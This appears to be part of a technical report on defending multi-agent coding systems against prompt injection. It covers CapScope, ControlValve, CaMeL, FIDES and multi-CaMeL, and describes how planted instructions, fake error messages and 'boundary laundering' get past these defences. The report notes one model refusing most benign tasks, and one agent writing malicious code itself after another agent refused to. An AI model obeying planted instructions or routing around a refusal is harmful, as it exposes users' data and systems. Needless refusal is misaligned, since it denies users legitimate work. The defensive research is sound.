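| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 |
| One set for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 |
| A separate set for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because it covered obvious dangers, such as deleting whole folders, while the planted instructions asked for ordinary work. CapScope's agents still tried to take the harmful action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness stopped them in 31 of those. The improvement therefore came mainly from the harness rather than from more cautious agents.

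All three failures came from AGENTS.md. According to Bouras and colleagues, a harmful action can get through if an agent's permissions are broader than its task requires, or if the planted text influences which permissions the orchestrator requests. Only the upper limit is fully protected from the attacker, because CapScope sets it before any agent reads the project's files.

The main drawback was that runs took longer, partly because agents often repeated a request after the harness had refused it. Of the seven failed repairs, only two failed because an upper limit left out a necessary permission. In two others, the agent running the tests found the right correction, but it never reached the agent that was allowed to make it. In the remaining three, the program passed its tests, but the run reached the time limit.

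This was a small test with one model and short programs, and the researchers didn't tailor the instructions to CapScope. An adaptive attacker would ask each agent for something it was allowed to do. For example, a tester with permission to run the tests can also run any project code they load, so it still needs a sandbox. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces such policies in the operating system, which handles file and network access even for programs that a permitted command starts.

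Permissions can also expire. If Cline had used short-lived credentials from the start, a token stolen in early February 2026 would have expired by February 17.

### Which agent may follow which

Separate permissions would not have stopped the attack with the supplier's price list, because the coder was allowed to run programs. The harm came from the sequence of calls from the file reader to the planner to the coder.

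Jha, Triedman and colleagues proposed ControlValve in their 2025 follow-up, after showing that attackers can evade checks in which a language model judges whether a step serves the user's goal. ControlValve generates a graph of permitted sequences of agent calls, along with rules for each call, and blocks any call that doesn't comply. The idea comes from control-flow integrity, an older security technique that restricts a running program to execution paths that a policy permits.

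If $E$ is the set of permitted handovers, agent $b$ may act after agent $a$ only if

$$(a,b) \in E.$$

The planner only has to call the file reader and get its report to summarise the price list. The coder isn't in the graph for this job, so the planner cannot tell it to run the file. The graph has to be fixed before the file reader opens the list. Otherwise, the attacker could influence it too.

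In one trial by Triedman and colleagues, the coder refused to write a malicious program, so the agent that reads files wrote one itself and added a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. A sequence limit that allowed the third agent to run only code from the coder would have prevented the attack.

Limiting the sequence of calls gives less protection when the job is to write software. To repair the checkout page, the planner needs to call the file reader, the coder and the tester, perhaps several times, so the permitted sequences include those an attacker would use. Teams that worked in a fixed order were also vulnerable in the original experiments. For software jobs, the rules for each call matter more than the graph of permitted sequences. For instance, the planner might be allowed to call the coder to edit the checkout page, but not to run a file from a supplier.

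### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, sets the whole plan before any agent reads untrusted text. It builds on Willison's 2023 design, which uses two language models. A privileged model makes the plan and can use tools, but untrusted text goes only to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks CaMeL to update the catalogue from a supplier's price list and email a confirmation to the contact named in the list. CaMeL would work as follows:

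1. The privileged model reads the request but not the price list. It writes a short program to open the list, extract the prices and the contact's address, update the catalogue and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It stores the text of the price list with a label recording where it came from.
3. The quarantined model extracts the prices and the address. The interpreter gives them the same label because they come from the same file.
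4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policy. The policy lets the supplier's data change prices, so the update goes ahead. It allows emails only to known addresses, so the interpreter asks the owner about a new one.

If the price list contained a fake error message with instructions to run the file, the quarantined model might treat it as real. But that model can't run anything, and the program has no step that runs the file. The attacker could still supply a wrong price or put their own email address in the list. Willison's original design had no protection against a false address, which is why CaMeL adds labels and checks.

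Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks, and they attribute many of the failures to the way it treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They work for a security company and propose their own additions to CaMeL.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that only two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a payment requested in a document the user had told the agent to follow, which is outside CaMeL's stated scope. The other was a harmless quotation from hotel reviews that the scoring software misclassified as an attack. In the paper's repeat of the evaluation, CaMeL stopped every attack with its policy checks on but completed far fewer tasks, while attacks succeeded with the checks off.

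Two of those successes occurred when the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction required. Although the program was fixed, the file's contents determined which actions it took. A coding agent that has to follow AGENTS.md or carry out the request in a bug report could have the same problem.

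### FIDES: labels that limit the next step

Programmers often can't plan a repair until they have read the error message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the agent chooses its steps as it works, and labels determine which steps it may take.

One label records who may have influenced a piece of data, and the other who may read it. Let $W_x$ be the people who could have written $x$, and $R_x$ those who may read it. If the agent combines $x$ with $y$, the labels of the result are

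$$W_{xy}=W_x\cup W_y, \qquad R_{xy}=R_x\cap R_y.$$

For example, a summary of both the owner's notes and a stranger's bug report could have been influenced by either person, and only someone allowed to read both sources may read the summary. A simpler version labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The policy can then block risky actions, such as publishing the shop, if untrusted data influenced the agent's decision.

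FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model until it is needed, because an agent that had read one bug report could otherwise do little else. A quarantined model can also answer a limited question about the text, such as whether the report concerns the checkout page. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to contain a malicious instruction. The AgentDojo evaluation did not use these limited answers.

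With the policy checks on, no attack in AgentDojo violated the policy, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
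| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent also had policy checks. The average completion rate across the four groups of tasks fell from about 84% for an ordinary agent without checks to 50% for FIDES. A better model reduced this loss, with OpenAI's o1 raising the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

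FIDES could block more legitimate work in software development. In 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the right steps depended on what the agent found in the data, and FIDES blocked many of these tasks by design. The right steps in debugging nearly always depend on what the agent finds. AgentDojo has no coding tasks, so the results don't show how often FIDES would stop a legitimate repair.

More specific labels might help. Fu and colleagues suggest linking each error message to what its sender is authorised to do. The payment service's message could then lead the coder to correct the payment request but not to open a login key. The harness could apply the label based on which service it contacted, without relying on the message's text. Fu and colleagues did not build or test this defence, and someone would have to decide what each service may influence.

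### Protected agents that instruct one another

Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL does not fully protect the team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, an orchestrator summarised the results and a third agent sent messages. All three used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague, but the database contained a planted instruction to send a copy to an outsider.

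The first two agents followed their original plans. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes between agents. They did not turn on CaMeL's policies about where data may go, which could have blocked the email.

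The multi-CaMeL design splits each request between agents into an instruction and attached data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. In the web shop, the planner could tell the coder to fix the fault described in an attached bug report. The coder's privileged model would then have to plan the repair without reading the report, so the design would be hard to use for debugging.

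For the evaluation, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
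| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only about nine of 4,745 attempts succeeded against individually protected agents, and all of them used boundary laundering. The measured benefit of multi-CaMeL is therefore small. The better argument for it is that it blocks this route even for attacks the benchmark doesn't contain.

The low rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 without CaMeL show some progress in the models themselves. The measurements were independent and used teams of agents, but the attacks were not adaptive and the tasks did not involve coding. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's 0% as general resistance, because adaptive attacks in large-scale testing have succeeded at least occasionally against every leading model tested. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks with no attack present, so general caution may explain part of its low rate.

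On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by another 0.85, so these reductions may continue to shrink as models improve.

Even multi-CaMeL lets untrusted data choose between steps already in the plan. If the web shop's plan is to publish the code when the tests pass and return it to the coder when they fail, an attacker who can fake the test result can get the code published. The plan allows this because publishing is one of its steps. To prevent this, the harness would have to get the result directly from a test program that the coder cannot change.

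### Why malicious code can obey every limit

The limits described so far control what agents do during development, but the program they write will later run with different permissions. For example, the coder may have no access to customers' card numbers, even though the finished checkout page needs them to take payments.

A fooled coder can add the card-copying function just by editing the checkout page, which it is allowed to do. The planner is allowed to call the coder for such edits, and a CaMeL plan to repair the page would include a step that saves the new code. The tester runs the code in a sandbox without network access, so the function fails to send anything, but the payment tests can still pass. The release job then publishes the approved code.

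Containing an agent's actions is different from containing its output. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL checks the data going into its tools but not the agent's final answer, and they suggest scanning that answer for suspicious text. An office assistant's answer is usually something a person reads, but in software development the answer is code, and scanning it for suspicious instructions is not enough.

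Provenance labels can help a reviewer decide which code to read carefully, such as a new function on the checkout page based on a stranger's bug report. But FIDES's rules would label all code based on that report as untrusted. Blocking such code would stop the team from fixing most reported bugs, so somebody has to review and approve it. If the reviewer mistakenly approved malicious code, it would receive a trusted label. Labels also don't identify the problem when an agent copies code that lacks a security check from the owner's own code, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

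A reproducible build produces exactly the same program every time from the same source code. Independent people can build the program and compare it with the published version. A difference could reveal files altered during the release, as an attacker could have done through Cline's shared cache. However, if the malicious function is in the source code, every correct build will include it.

Signed changes have the same limits as signed messages. Having the coder sign its changes would expose the attacker's edit in the Bowers experiment, but a malicious function that the coder was tricked into writing would also carry a valid signature.

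Of these four measures, only human approval can involve judging what the code does. But people tire of approving things, as Willison also warns, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate the approver. Bouras and colleagues turned human approval off in their experiment, so their results don't show whether people would have made good decisions.

Approving code is also harder than approving an action. The owner can quickly reject a request to send a password file to an unknown address, but might need an hour to understand a large change to the login system. A person in a hurry could easily misjudge it, as the AI reviewer in the *PRWeaver* experiment misjudged the changes to the "trust this browser" feature.

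Asking for approval only when the risk is high can reduce the burden. Tallam and Miller propose letting agents read public information freely, asking for a quick confirmation before internal changes, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders. The web shop could require a person to read every change to payments, logins and releases. But if the catalogue runs in the same program as the checkout, malicious code in the catalogue may be able to read card numbers, so the owner would first have to separate the two.

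The owner can also limit which addresses the finished shop can contact. Its server could be allowed to contact only the payment company and the shop's own database, and the website can restrict which addresses its pages may contact from customers' browsers. The card-copying function could not then reach the stranger's server, even if every agent and reviewer had missed it. The coding agents must not be able to change these rules, because an agent that can write the function could also add the stranger's address to the list of allowed addresses.

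Such rules would not fix an invoice page that shows any customer's invoice to anyone who types in its number. The page needs permission to read invoices and send them to visitors, so showing someone the wrong invoice would look like normal activity on the server. To find this flaw before release, someone has to test whether one customer can open another's invoice.
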